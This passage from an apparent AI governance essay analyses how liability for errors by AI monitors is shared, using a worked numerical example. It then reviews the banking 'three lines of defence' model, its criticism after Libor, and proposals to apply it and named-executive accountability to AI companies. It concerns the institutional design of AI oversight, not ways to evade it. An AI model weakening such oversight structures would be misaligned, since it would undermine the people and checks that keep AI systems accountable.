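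The running example shows why the second effect is not guaranteed. Suppose a company bears the whole $1,000 loss and reviews the actions itself. It believes that a monitor it has bought catches 99% of errors, but the true rate is 90%. It chooses a vigilance of 0.2, so expected losses are $1.60 per action. If the law moves half the liability to the monitor's manufacturer, the company's vigilance falls to 0.1 and expected losses rise to $1.80. If the manufacturer responds by raising the true catch rate to 99%, expected losses fall to $0.18. In this example, sharing liability helps only because the manufacturer can improve the monitor. Requiring the manufacturer to correct the company's belief would also help.

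Obidzinski and Oytana assume that both sides can pay damages, but they cite Hay and Spier's finding that the manufacturer may need to pay those a consumer cannot afford. An individual reviewer is in much the same position as that consumer, which is another reason not to place most of the liability on the reviewer.

### Three lines of defence

Banks have long divided responsibility for risk among internal layers. Under the "three lines of defence", the staff who take risks, such as traders, are the first to manage them. Specialists in risk and compliance set limits and challenge the traders' decisions. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board.

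The three lines of defence did not prevent the banking failures of the 2000s. After banks' manipulation of Libor, a benchmark interest rate, became a scandal, the UK Parliament set up a Commission on Banking Standards. Its 2013 report, *Changing Banking for Good*, concluded that the three lines had given banks a misplaced sense of security, blurred responsibility and diluted accountability. It also found that risk and compliance staff lacked the status to challenge the people who earned the money, and that much of the work had become box-ticking.

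These are different failures. Blurred responsibility can lead to free riding. Low status leaves compliance officers without the power to stop problems they see, which is different from reduced effort. Box-ticking makes the lines miss the same problems. If each line independently caught 70% of problems, the three together would catch about 97%. But if the second and third lines only read the first line's paperwork, they cannot find whatever it leaves out, and the total may be little better than 70%.

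Jonas Schuett has nevertheless proposed the model for AI companies, in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams would form the first line, risk and compliance specialists the second, and internal auditors the third. He argues that this could reveal risks that nobody is managing and give the board information that does not come from the executives it supervises. The commission's criticisms suggest that an AI company should test whether the second line can actually delay a release, and whether auditors examine the systems themselves or only reports about them. The criticisms do not refute the proposal, since a company with unclear responsibilities may do even worse.

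Britain responded to the commission by making named people responsible. Since 2016, banks have had to state which senior manager answers for each important area, and regulators can penalise a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. Unlike a reviewer used as a liability sponge, a senior manager at an AI developer can hire more reviewers, change the monitor's settings or stop a deployment. Barrett and colleagues, by contrast, recommend that safety cases carry the company's name instead of employees' names, so that people can criticise the cases more freely. A company could do both by letting its staff write and challenge the safety case without blame, and making one executive answer for the decision to rely on it.
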